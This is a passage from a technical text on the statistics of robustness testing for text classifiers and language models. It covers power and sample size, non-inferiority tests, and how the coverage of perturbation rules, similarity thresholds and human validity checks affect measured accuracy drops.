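The formula assumes large samples and one variant per text. Card and colleagues describe a more general simulation method, which has five steps for a perturbation test.

1. Choose a test-set size, a true drop and a flip rate. The probability of a harmful flip is then (ψ + δ)/2 and that of a helpful flip is (ψ − δ)/2. For a 1-point drop at a 5% flip rate, these are 3% and 2%.
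2. Generate an artificial test set by giving each text a harmful flip, a helpful flip or no flip, at random with these probabilities.
3. Calculate the drop and the p-value from McNemar's test.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.
5. Count the repetitions in which the p-value is at or below 0.05 and the drop has the right sign. Their share of the total is the power.

With 1,000 texts, a 1-point drop and a 5% flip rate, the power is about 29%. To plan for another kind of test, the tester only has to change how the program generates the data and calculates the p-value, for example by generating several correlated variants of each text and using a clustered test.

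Card and colleagues suggest estimating the inputs to a power calculation from validation data, which developers keep for checking a model before the final test. On SQuAD 2.0, pairs of models agreed on nearly the same share of questions in the validation set as in the test set, with a correlation of 0.99. They also advise calculating power under a range of assumptions, since there is rarely one correct value.

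The number of test texts has to be planned before the test. Calculating power afterwards from the measured drop is uninformative, because the result depends almost entirely on the p-value. When p is exactly 0.05, the calculated power is about 50% regardless of the data.

### Benchmarks in 2020 and language models since then

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest accuracy difference that several standard test sets could detect with 80% power. They compared new models with the best ones as of May 2020 and used past results to predict how often two models would agree. Their figures apply to differences between models, but the same arithmetic holds when comparing accuracy on two versions of a text.

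| Test set | Task | Size | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Recognize paraphrases | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | Classify sentiment | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | The same, with three labels | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | Recognize duplicate questions | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

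RTE is larger than SST-2 but has a larger minimum detectable difference. The formula implies that one model was right and the other wrong on about 2.4% of texts in SST-2 and 5.8% in RTE. For a perturbation test on SST-2 with a 5% flip rate, the smallest detectable drop would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.02. Card and colleagues also estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they collected had adequate power.

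Miller (2024) gives similar advice for language models and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming a variance of 1/9, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 11%. At that rate, detecting a 1-point drop would take about 8,700 questions, so 1,000 is a low target for the drops that perturbation tests often report.

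Miller also shows that repeated sampling can make smaller differences detectable when a model's answers are random. In an example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro. For four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, the benchmark's 12,032 questions were too few to detect a gap of the measured size with 80% power. Allowing for correlation between questions on the same subject raised this to six pairs. On another benchmark with 10,042 questions, two models were 0.46 points apart with a p-value of 0.049, but the benchmark had about half the questions needed for 80% power. The same would be true of any result with a p-value near 0.05, because the measured difference is then about 1.96 standard errors, while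 80% power requires a true difference of 2.8, and (1.96/2.8)² is about one half.

Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives about half the correct number. It calculates a sample size from the variance of one accuracy, then multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation between the two predictions. This leaves out the variance of the second accuracy. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

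*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which tested language-model agents on 60 tasks per benchmark, gives lower limits for much smaller test sets. An exact McNemar test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Six of 60 tasks is 10 points, so no smaller measured difference could be significant, and the true difference would have to be about 13 points for 80% power. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 800 tasks even if no task flipped the other way. Helpful flips only increase the number needed, so this is close to the minimum for any perturbation test.

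Power can also differ between comparisons within one study. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates a separate minimum detectable effect for each pair of methods it tests on questions about videos. Two of the comparisons used the same number of questions, but a 3.0-point effect in the one with few flips was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point effect in the one with many.

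### Why significant drops from small test sets are too large

When power is low, a measured drop usually has to be larger than the true drop to be significant. If the true drop is again 1 point and the flip rate is 5%, a drop measured on 1,000 texts is significant only if it exceeds about 1.4 points, so an experiment that measures the drop accurately finds no significant result. The 29% of experiments that do find one measure an average drop of about 1.8 points, almost twice the true value. With 3,900 texts, the average significant drop would be about 1.13 points.

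Card and colleagues call this exaggeration of the drop a Type M error, where M stands for magnitude. If researchers publish only significant drops, classifiers will look more fragile than they are. The problem is worse when a tester tries several rewording rules on a small test set and reports the one with the most significant drop. Repeating the experiment on new texts would probably give a smaller drop, even if the rule has a real effect.

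### Why "no significant drop" does not show robustness

A non-significant drop may mean only that the test set is too small. On 200 texts with a 5% flip rate, even a true drop of 3 points would be significant less than half the time. A developer could therefore make almost any classifier look robust by testing it on few enough texts.

In an extreme example from *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, one change of wording improved a model's score by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable effect for that model was 34.9 points. The data could neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size, and the paper reports the improvement as an estimate with an interval.

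Researchers sometimes write "no significant decrease" without reporting a statistical test. In *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*, a later study from Wells Fargo, Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021) used classifiers to sort 2,147 customer complaints by product. When they replaced randomly chosen words, one classifier's accuracy fell from 0.88 to between 0.86 and 0.87. They describe this as no significant decrease but give no p-value. If the larger drop was exactly 2 points, the classifier got a net 43 fewer complaints right, which would be statistically significant unless more than about 22% of the complaints flipped between right and wrong. Because of rounding, the drop could have been anywhere from 1 to 3 points, but it was probably statistically significant. They may have meant that it was too small to matter.

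### Testing for non-inferiority

To support a claim of robustness, the tester needs to show that the true drop is smaller than some limit. A non-inferiority test does this. The tester fixes a margin m in advance, the smallest drop that would matter in practice, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true drop is at least m. At the one-sided 5% level, the classifier passes if

d + 1.645 × standard error < m

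where d is the measured drop. The left-hand side is the upper end of the 90% confidence interval.

In both examples used earlier to explain McNemar's test, accuracy dropped by 0.9 points on 1,000 texts. The upper limit on the drop is 1.4 points with nine harmful flips and no helpful ones, and 1.8 points with 20 harmful and 11 helpful ones. Both classifiers would pass with a 2-point margin and fail with a 1-point margin. Testing for a drop, by contrast, gives a significant result only for the first classifier, even though its upper limit is lower.

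The number of texts needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / (m − δ)²

Ruling out a 1-point drop takes about 3,100 texts if the true drop is zero and the flip rate is 5%. It takes about 12,400 if the true drop is 0.5 points, because the test must then distinguish 0.5 points from 1. If the true drop is 1 point or more, the classifier should fail, and adding texts can't make it pass reliably.

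An equivalence test also rules out an improvement larger than m, using a second one-sided test in the other direction. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) proposes such tests for claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. He audited 16 published claims of this kind and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. He also analysed 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and in about 71% he found neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

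His sample sizes are too small for the equivalence test he names. In one example, two compressed versions of a model differed in correctness on 17.7% of 1,000 mathematics questions, and he calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would need 2,730 questions. That number gives 80% power for a one-sided non-inferiority test. Equivalence requires passing two one-sided tests, so its power is only about 60%, and reaching 80% would take roughly 3,800 questions. For a perturbation test, the non-inferiority test is usually enough, since few users would object if rewording improved accuracy.

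The margin has to come from the intended use. A 1-point drop increases the number of errors by a tenth at 90% accuracy and doubles it at 99%. A tester who chooses the margin after seeing the drop can always pick one that the classifier passes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one that its data support. For a perturbation test, this is the upper limit above, which readers can compare with the largest drop they would accept.

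### Negligible drops on very large test sets

With a million texts and a 5% flip rate, the minimum detectable drop is about 0.06 points, so almost any rewording rule will produce a statistically significant drop. The p-value is then of little use, so the tester has to compare the confidence interval with the margin.

The table shows four possible results at a 5% flip rate, with a 1-point margin.

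| Texts | Measured drop (points) | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Drop of 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 | No | No |
| 36,752 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 36,752 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 36,752 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 | Yes | No |

The first result is inconclusive, and more texts are needed. The third is a real drop, but negligible by the tester's standard. Amogh Singh's totals imply that at least 11 of the 1,707 comparisons in his analysis were of this kind, showing both a significant difference and equivalence within 2 points.

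*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports the same combination for four language models. The difference between the two languages was significant by McNemar's test, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin. That margin matched the benchmark's tolerance for grading difficulty, but it would be far too wide for a test of synonyms, where most reported drops are smaller than 4.8 points.

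Kübler and colleagues found a 0.29-point drop for a compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B on 20,282 questions. Pooling all the questions gave a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which would be almost exactly 0.05 in a two-sided test. The evidence for some loss is therefore moderate, but the 95% interval is only about 0.0 to 0.6 points. A developer who can accept a 1-point loss could use the compressed model whether or not the drop is significant.

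## How the perturbation rule changes the result

A large test set can measure an accuracy drop precisely, but only for the perturbation rule used. When Moradi and Samwald allowed one change per film review, BERT lost 2.1 points of accuracy when the change altered a verb's tense, 15.8 points when it reordered neighbouring words and 24.7 points when it replaced a word with a dictionary synonym.

### Coverage

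As long as a classifier always gives the same text the same label, all the flips occur among the texts that the rule changes. If it changes k of the n texts, its coverage is k/n and

(b − c)/n = (k/n) × (b − c)/k

In words, the overall drop is coverage times the drop among changed texts.

The overall drops of two rules aren't comparable unless the rules change similar shares of the inputs. In the Wells Fargo experiment, accuracy fell by 0.9 points when the program replaced nouns after verbs and by 3.9 points when it replaced adjectives before nouns. Singh and colleagues didn't publish the share of reviews each rule changed. If the noun rule changed 20% and the adjective rule 90%, accuracy on the changed reviews would have fallen by 4.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. The noun rule would then have done slightly more damage where it applied, despite its smaller overall drop.

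Coverage also depends on the texts. A long review is more likely than a tweet to contain an adjective before a noun, so the same rule will usually produce a smaller overall drop on tweets, even if the classifier handles rewording equally well in both.

Dividing the accuracy drop by coverage helps, but it doesn't make two rules fully comparable, because they may change different kinds of text. A rule that needs adjectives selects descriptive reviews, which may be easier or harder to classify than the rest. A fairer comparison uses only texts that both rules can change. When a program searches for variants that fool the classifier, coverage should count every text with at least one allowed variant. If the program saves only the successful changes and the tester counts only those, the drop among "changed" texts will always be 100%.

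*NL-Augmenter* (2021), a large collection of text transformations, prints the share of texts changed beside the change in score. Its transformations for robustness testing lowered one model's score by an average of 8.1% with a coverage of 0.59, and another's by 13.7% with a coverage of 0.88. Dividing by coverage gives 13.8% and 15.6%, so coverage could explain most of the gap between the two results. (This is only a rough calculation. It divides one average by another and assumes that the scores include the unchanged texts.)

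### The number of words changed

Changing more words usually increases the drop, but not in proportion. Moradi and Samwald repeated their tests with up to two, three and four changes per text. Averaged over their seven word-level rules, BERT's drop on film reviews rose from 11.0 points to 13.5, 15.1 and 16.7. The first change caused most of the drop, probably because the texts that BERT had only just classified correctly were the first to be misclassified.

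Other models don't follow this pattern. In the Wells Fargo experiment, DistilBERT lost more accuracy with the second and third replaced words than with the first. A tester therefore can't estimate the effect of replacing one word by dividing the drop from three replacements by three.

A mild rule may also fail to separate models that a stronger one would. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* compares four differently trained versions of a classifier. With 30% synonym substitution, their curves partly overlap. At 50% and 100%, two of the versions lose clearly less performance than the other two. Replacing medical concepts lowers performance more than replacing ordinary synonyms, so the result depends on the kind of word replaced as well as the number.

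### Variation across rules

The six replacement drops in the Wells Fargo experiment average 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points. If they were a random sample of possible rules, the standard error of their mean would be 1.07/√6, or 0.44 points. With only six values, the 95% interval needs a factor of 2.57 instead of 1.96:

2.3 ± 2.57 × 0.44 = 1.2 to 3.4 points

This is far wider than the sampling error of any one rule. With 36,752 reviews and a flip rate of 5%, the margin of error for a single drop is only about ±0.2 points. It rises to ±0.5 points at 23.7%, the highest flip rate consistent with the published adjective–noun result. Testing more rules would therefore narrow the interval for the mean much more than adding reviews would.

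The interval describes the average over all possible rules. The same calculation gives a much wider range for a single new rule, from −0.7 to 5.3 points.

These intervals assume that the six rules are independent draws from a larger population of rules, with drops that roughly follow a normal distribution. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out a similar assumption for different wordings of a prompt. The wordings have to be exchangeable, which roughly means nobody has a reason in advance to expect one to behave differently from another. They also have to measure the same thing, so the task, answer format and scoring must stay fixed.

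The six rules don't meet this standard very well. Singh and colleagues chose them by hand, and replacing adjectives predictably affects a sentiment model more than replacing verbs. The rules also come in three pairs, which apply to adverb–adjective, adjective–noun and verb–noun combinations. Treating each pair as one observation gives an interval of −0.5 to 5.1 points. The range of 1.2 to 3.4 points is therefore a rough guide to how much the choice of rule matters, and it is probably too narrow.

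### Repeated draws under one rule

If a rule picks replacements at random, running it again on the same texts gives a different drop. Let q_i be the probability that the classifier mislabels a random variant of text i. With a separate draw for each text, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is

√(Σ q_i(1 − q_i)) / n

Texts that the classifier always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the variation between runs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts have a q of 0.5 and the other 900 never vary. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then 0.5 points, and two runs of the same test will differ by more than a point about 16% of the time. Averaging several draws per text reduces this variation.

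The paired confidence interval includes the noise from choosing replacements at random if the program chooses them separately for each text, because each score then depends on both a random text and a random variant. It doesn't include the noise from a random choice that applies to the whole test set. If the program picks "fantastic" to replace "good" in every review, picking "great" instead could change hundreds of predictions. The tester would have to repeat the test with several replacement lists to see how much the result depends on the list.

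Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, added up to five paraphrases of each benchmark question and found that language models kept producing more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting expected accuracy over paraphrases as one of several measures, since accuracy on a single wording can hide this instability.

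### Similarity thresholds

A filter that looks like a technical detail can change the result more than any other part of the perturbation rule. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, now a historical model, in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They trained it to sort AG News articles by topic and to classify Yelp reviews, then ran four search methods on 1,000 test texts from each data set. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the search turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

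Three of the methods, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, set no minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, without checking whether they fit the context. BERT-Attack and BAE use words that BERT predicts for a position in the text, and BAE also sets a strict minimum on the similarity between the original and reworded sentences. Hauser and colleagues required all three methods to use replacements with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, measured in an embedding that places antonyms far apart.

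| Method | AG News, original rule | AG News, similarity ≥ 0.5 | Yelp, original rule | Yelp, similarity ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

BERT's accuracy on the original news articles was 94.57%. A success rate of 64.95% would lower that to about 33%, while a rate of 16.38% would lower it to about 79%. So with the same model and search, one added condition shrinks the drop from about 61 points to about 15.

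The fourth method, TextFooler, already required a word similarity of at least 0.5 and succeeded on 84.99% of the news articles. It also required a minimum sentence similarity, but the program compared each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a very different text. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, the success rate fell to 24.95%. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences reduced it further, to 7.51%.

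A stricter threshold removes bad replacements, but it also gives the search fewer words to try. Deleting candidates at random would also lower the attack's success rate, so these figures don't prove that BERT handles good synonyms well.

Thresholds also can't be compared directly across embeddings, even when they are as close as 0.45 and 0.5. Singh and colleagues applied their threshold of 0.45 to a standard embedding, which doesn't push antonyms apart, so they needed a separate check on polarity.

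Choosing the right threshold is difficult even within one embedding. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a change preserves the meaning, and requiring a minimum average score. This gives thresholds of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Hauser and colleagues object that these exclude many replacements that their own raters accepted. A threshold strict enough to exclude invalid variants also excludes valid ones, so the tester still needs people to check the output.

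### Human ratings of replaced words

Hauser and colleagues took 100 word replacements from each method and showed them to crowdworkers with some of the surrounding text. Ten workers rated each replacement on whether it preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The average ratings ran from 1.85 for BAE to 3.47 for TextFooler, all below the neutral value of 4. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree".

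Most successful searches changed several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the replacements in a text were acceptable. Let p(i) be the share of successful variants with i changed words, and v the probability that one replacement preserves the meaning. The estimate is

P(all replacements valid) = Σ p(i) × v^i

With v = 0.24, a variant has a 24% chance of being valid if one word is changed, 5.8% if two are changed, and 1.4% if three are changed. Averaged over the actual numbers of changed words, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore conclude that 96 to 99% of the successful variants don't preserve the meaning.

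Multiplying v by itself assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that 4% is probably too high, since several slightly odd words together may distort a text more than each does alone. Dependence could also make the true share higher than 4%, because there may be good synonyms for every word in some texts and for none in others. In the extreme case, where the replacements in a text are either all valid or all invalid and the chance of each doesn't depend on how many there are, about 24% of TextFooler's variants would be valid. Most would still be invalid, but the estimate of 96% depends heavily on assuming independence.

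### Preserving the meaning and preserving the label

The crowdworkers judged whether each change preserved the meaning, which is a stricter test than whether the text still deserves its original label. In the radio review from the Wells Fargo experiment, for example, replacing "good" with "fantastic" makes the complaint milder, because a station with fantastic reception can be hard to find even where good reception is easy to get. The meaning changes a little, but the review is still negative, so the variant is valid for a sentiment test.

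Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-replacement methods against DistilBERT sentiment models. They showed 378 participants a mix of unaltered texts and variants that had fooled the models. Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that participants would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. Participants also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations can't explain all of the disagreement. If participants misjudged altered texts at the same rate, the alterations really changed about 22% of the labels.

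Four of the methods appear in both studies:

| Method | Mean rating for meaning (1–7), Hauser and colleagues | Estimated share with all replacements valid, Hauser and colleagues | Share given the original label, Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | slightly less than 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | below 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 1.85 | about 1% | 55.4% |

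The two studies rank the methods in the same order, but their percentages are far apart. Nearly all of TextFooler's variants fail the first study's test, while participants in the second labelled them almost as accurately as unaltered texts. The studies used different texts, but most of the gap is probably because the first tested whether the rewording kept the meaning and the second tested whether it kept the label. Accuracy is measured against the label, so the estimate of 96 to 99% shouldn't be read as the share of flips where the tester's rewording changed the correct label.

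BAE's 55.4% is barely better than guessing between two labels. BAE accepts replacement words that fit the blank left by the original, and "terrible" fits most blanks that "wonderful" does, so a replacement can change the correct label. A search for variants that change the classifier's prediction tends to select these invalid variants, because an accurate classifier is most likely to change its prediction when the correct label changes.

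Word replacements written by people can also change a text's sentiment. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that 58% of human-written variants in one group kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% in another. The groups appear to be the attempts that fooled the classifier and those that didn't.

Random rules also produce invalid variants. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge their altered texts. The participants judged that 94% of the texts with spelling errors, repeated words or changed verbs were understandable and kept their meaning. When words were deleted, replaced with synonyms or shuffled, or negations were added or removed, they judged that 39% of the texts were still meaningful and consistent with the label, 12% needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense.

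Moradi and Samwald therefore had annotators correct or discard variants from three of these rules until they had 200 usable ones per data set, which took about a minute per variant. They didn't check the variants with shuffled words, so many of the texts behind BERT's 15.8-point drop under that rule may be ones that people couldn't label either. The checked results are hard to compare with the original accuracy, because BERT's 67.5% with synonyms comes from 200 selected variants and its original 92.2% comes from the full test set. The 67.5% has a margin of error of about ±6.5 points from sampling alone, and the selected reviews may have been harder to classify even before they were reworded.

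### Small drops from invalid variants alone

Even a perfect classifier can show a small accuracy drop if the rule produces a few invalid variants. Suppose a rule changes 60% of the texts in a two-label test set, and 3% of the changed texts, or 1.8% of all texts, should now have the other label. A perfect classifier gives these texts their new, correct labels, but the test still scores its answers against the old ones, so its measured accuracy drops by 1.8 points.

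A significance test can't be used to detect this. On 1,000 texts there would be 18 harmful flips and no helpful ones, which gives an exact p-value below 0.0001. The drop is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from the rule.

An imperfect classifier loses slightly less accuracy, because some of its mistakes match the old label. At 90% accuracy, it matches the old label on 90% of these texts before the change and 10% after, so the drop is 0.6 × 0.03 × 0.8, or about 1.4 points.

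To measure this effect, the tester can ask people to label a random sample of the changed texts without showing them the old label or the classifier's prediction. The sample has to be fairly large. If 6 of 200 texts no longer fit their old label, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. At 60% coverage, invalid variants could then lower a perfect classifier's measured accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

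Checking only the harmful flips takes less work, and *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses a similar idea to calculate a "real" success rate for searches. For an accuracy drop, though, this check misses variants whose correct label has changed while the classifier keeps the old one. The test counts those predictions as correct when they are wrong.

Tests of language models have the same problem. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), replacing words in students' answers with synonyms hurt a model's grading more than any other edit tested, including typos. In two of the paper's examples, the model marked a correct answer as wrong after the substitution. The paper notes that this can happen when the new word changes the meaning or breaks the grammar, in which case the lower grade may be fair.

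Romanou and colleagues count a variant as equivalent if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. They had people and a language model check the four word-level edits most likely to break this rule: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words.

### Synonyms and syntax on MMLU

Kostić and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU dropped by an average of 7.72 points with synonym rewrites and 1.64 points with syntax rewrites. They conclude from this gap that language models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. But the two rules also differ in coverage, in how much they change the text, and probably in validity.

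The synonym rule rewrote whole items, including the answer options. The syntax rule changed only sentences that met certain conditions. For example, turning an active sentence into a passive one required a direct object, a subject other than "it" and a main verb other than "have". Kostić and colleagues don't report how many questions met any of the conditions. If the synonym rule changed every question and the syntax rule changed half of them, the accuracy drop from the syntax rule would be about 3.3 points among the questions it changed. The syntax rule would have to have changed only 21% of questions to explain the whole difference between the two rules' accuracy drops, so the number of questions changed probably isn't the only cause.

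The validity of the reworded questions could matter more. One printed example asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. The correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, but the synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". The wrong options changed too, with "Expectancy-value" becoming "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model made these changes even though it had been instructed to keep specialist terms.

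A psychologist could probably still answer this question, so it may be valid in the narrow sense, but it is harder without the familiar name. In other questions, replacing a term could leave no correct option. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites, so nobody knows how often this happened.

GPT-OSS-120b scored 86.1% on the original questions and 9.7 points lower on the perturbed ones. If the model had to guess among four options whenever a question was spoiled, spoiling only 16% of the questions would account for the entire drop.

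Two patterns in the results fit this explanation. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer string unchanged, the gap between the rules was much smaller, with average F1 drops of 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for syntax. On MMLU, models with higher scores generally lost more. For the 21 models that scored above 30%, the synonym drop was between 15% and 24% of the model's accuracy above guessing. If the rewriting had made a fixed portion of the questions unanswerable, one would expect every model to lose roughly the same share of that accuracy.

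Neither pattern rules out the explanation Kostić and colleagues prefer. A model that had memorized the original questions would also lose points when the wording changed, and stronger models may have memorized more of them. SQuAD also differs from MMLU in that the answer is in the passage and the model doesn't need to recall a technical term. Asking subject experts to answer a few hundred rewritten questions would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the 7.72 points are better evidence about this synonym rule than about synonyms in general.

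### Evidence that the type of perturbation matters little

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, reach the very different conclusion that perturbations of different types are "largely equivalent" and act as arbitrary noise. They tested nine open-weight language models on 100 examples from each of six data sets. They used 24 combinations of settings, varying the prompt template's wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the model's answers and the amount of meaningless noise, such as tabs in place of spaces.

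Ashury-Tahan and colleagues then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes. About 70% of the p-values were not significant, and no setting explained more than about 0.5% of the variation. They also cite ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, on which no single type of perturbation was consistently the hardest.

A factor that explains a tiny share of the variation in right-or-wrong scores can still produce a noticeable accuracy drop, because most of that variation comes from some questions being harder than others. On MMLU, the noise setting explains about 0.1% of the variation. But the published sum of squares, with about 7,200 answers for each of the three noise levels, implies that accuracy differed by 3.4 to 3.9 points between the best and worst levels. The same calculation gives a difference of about 1.0 point between the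 two prompt templates. Compared with the drops discussed here, these differences are not negligible.

Tran cites an estimate by Romanou and colleagues that input phrasing accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's measured performance. That share also depends on what else varies in the experiment.

The evidence for equivalence is stronger on easy tasks. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that all nine models classified with 95 to 97% accuracy, accuracy differed by about 0.4 points between noise levels and about 0.1 between templates. None of the settings had a significant effect. The choice among these surface changes may matter little for a current language model that classifies sentiment this well. But none of the 24 combinations replaced words inside the reviews, so the experiment didn't test the kind of rule that Singh and colleagues or Kostić and colleagues used.

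## Average-case and worst-case accuracy

A classifier can mislabel a few of a text's many variants with little effect on average-case accuracy, but for worst-case accuracy, the text counts as wrong if even one variant is mislabeled.

### Definitions

Let V_i be the set of variants that a rule allows for text i. If the rule can't change the text, V_i contains only the original. The tester gives each variant a probability, such as an equal chance for all of them, and q_i is again the probability that the classifier mislabels a variant drawn this way. Over n texts,

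average-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σ (1 − q_i)

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σ w_i

where w_i is 1 if the classifier labels every variant in V_i correctly and 0 if it gets even one wrong.

Suppose a rule allows 20 replacements for "good" in the radio review, and only "fantastic" causes an error. If each replacement is equally likely, the probability of an error, q_i, is 5%. The review then adds 0.95 to the average-case sum and 0 to the worst-case sum.

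Worst-case accuracy can't exceed average-case accuracy. A text with no failing variants adds 1 to both sums, while any other text adds 0 to the worst-case sum and 1 − q_i, which can't be negative, to the average-case sum. If every variant has some chance of being drawn, the two accuracies are equal only when each text passes on all its variants or fails on all of them.

Average-case accuracy can be higher than accuracy on the original texts. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 49.2% with the original wording, but averaged 52.4% across the originals and their paraphrases. Worst-case accuracy can't exceed original accuracy if each original is included among its variants, as in *S-GBT*.

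### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models label all 1,000 original texts correctly. One, the scattered model, fails on 2% of the variants of every text. The other, the concentrated model, fails on every variant of 20 texts and on no variant of the other 980.

Both models have an average-case accuracy of 98%, a drop of 2 points. The scattered model's worst-case accuracy is 0%, because it gets at least one variant of every text wrong. The concentrated model still loses only 2 points in the worst case.

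A test with one random variant per text can't distinguish the scattered model from the concentrated one, since about 20 harmful flips are likely either way, but a test with two independent draws per text can. Out of 1,000 texts, the concentrated model fails on both draws for 20, while the scattered model does so for less than one (0.02², or 0.04%). In general, the share of texts that fail twice estimates the mean of q_i². Subtracting the square of the mean q_i gives the variance of q_i, which measures how unevenly the errors are spread over the texts.

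### Why the gap grows with the number of variants

If the classifier fails on a share q of a text's variants, the probability of finding at least one failure in k random draws is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 1%, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1% with one draw and 99.3% with 500. The table shows the formula's results for the two imaginary models.

| Random variants tried per text | Texts with no failure, scattered model | Texts with no failure, concentrated model |
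|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 98% |
| 500 | below 0.01% | 98% |

When a rule allows more variants of each text, worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise, while average-case accuracy can move in either direction. Suppose each variant has an independent 1% chance of being misclassified. Average-case accuracy is then 99% however many variants the rule allows, but the chance that every variant of a text is classified correctly is 95% with five variants and 0.7% with 500. Worst-case accuracy falls more slowly than this in practice, because real variants of a text share most of their words and their errors tend to occur together.

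When a rule allows only a few variants, the average error rate limits how low worst-case accuracy can be. If each text has M equally likely variants, any text with a failing variant has a q_i of at least 1/M. An average error rate of e therefore means that at most M × e of the texts have a failing variant. With a 2% error rate and five variants per text, worst-case accuracy is at least 90%. With 50 or more variants, the same error rate no longer guarantees any worst-case accuracy above zero.

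### BERT on film reviews

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) measured both the average-case and worst-case accuracy of BERT. The longest texts it tested were IMDB film reviews, averaging 215 words. BERT correctly labelled 92.27% of the original test reviews as positive or negative. In the reworded reviews, at most 25% of the words could be replaced, each with a substitute chosen from up to five synonyms.

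For each review, they wanted the share of allowed variants that BERT labels correctly, which is 1 − q_i when all variants are equally likely. Counting them all was impossible, so they estimated the share from N random variants. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an estimate misses the true share by ε or more:

P(|estimate − true share| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Nε²)

To keep this probability below δ, N has to be larger than

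ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Yang and colleagues chose an error of ε = 0.025 and a confidence of 0.995 (δ = 0.005). The formula gives about 4,800 draws, and they used 5,000. The required number doesn't depend on how many variants exist, so 5,000 draws are enough even for a review with 10^31 variants.

Random draws can't establish that a review has no failing variant. Even if the classifier were correct on all 5,000 draws, up to about 0.06% of the variants could still fail (at 95% confidence). With 10^31 variants, that is up to about 6 × 10^27 failures.

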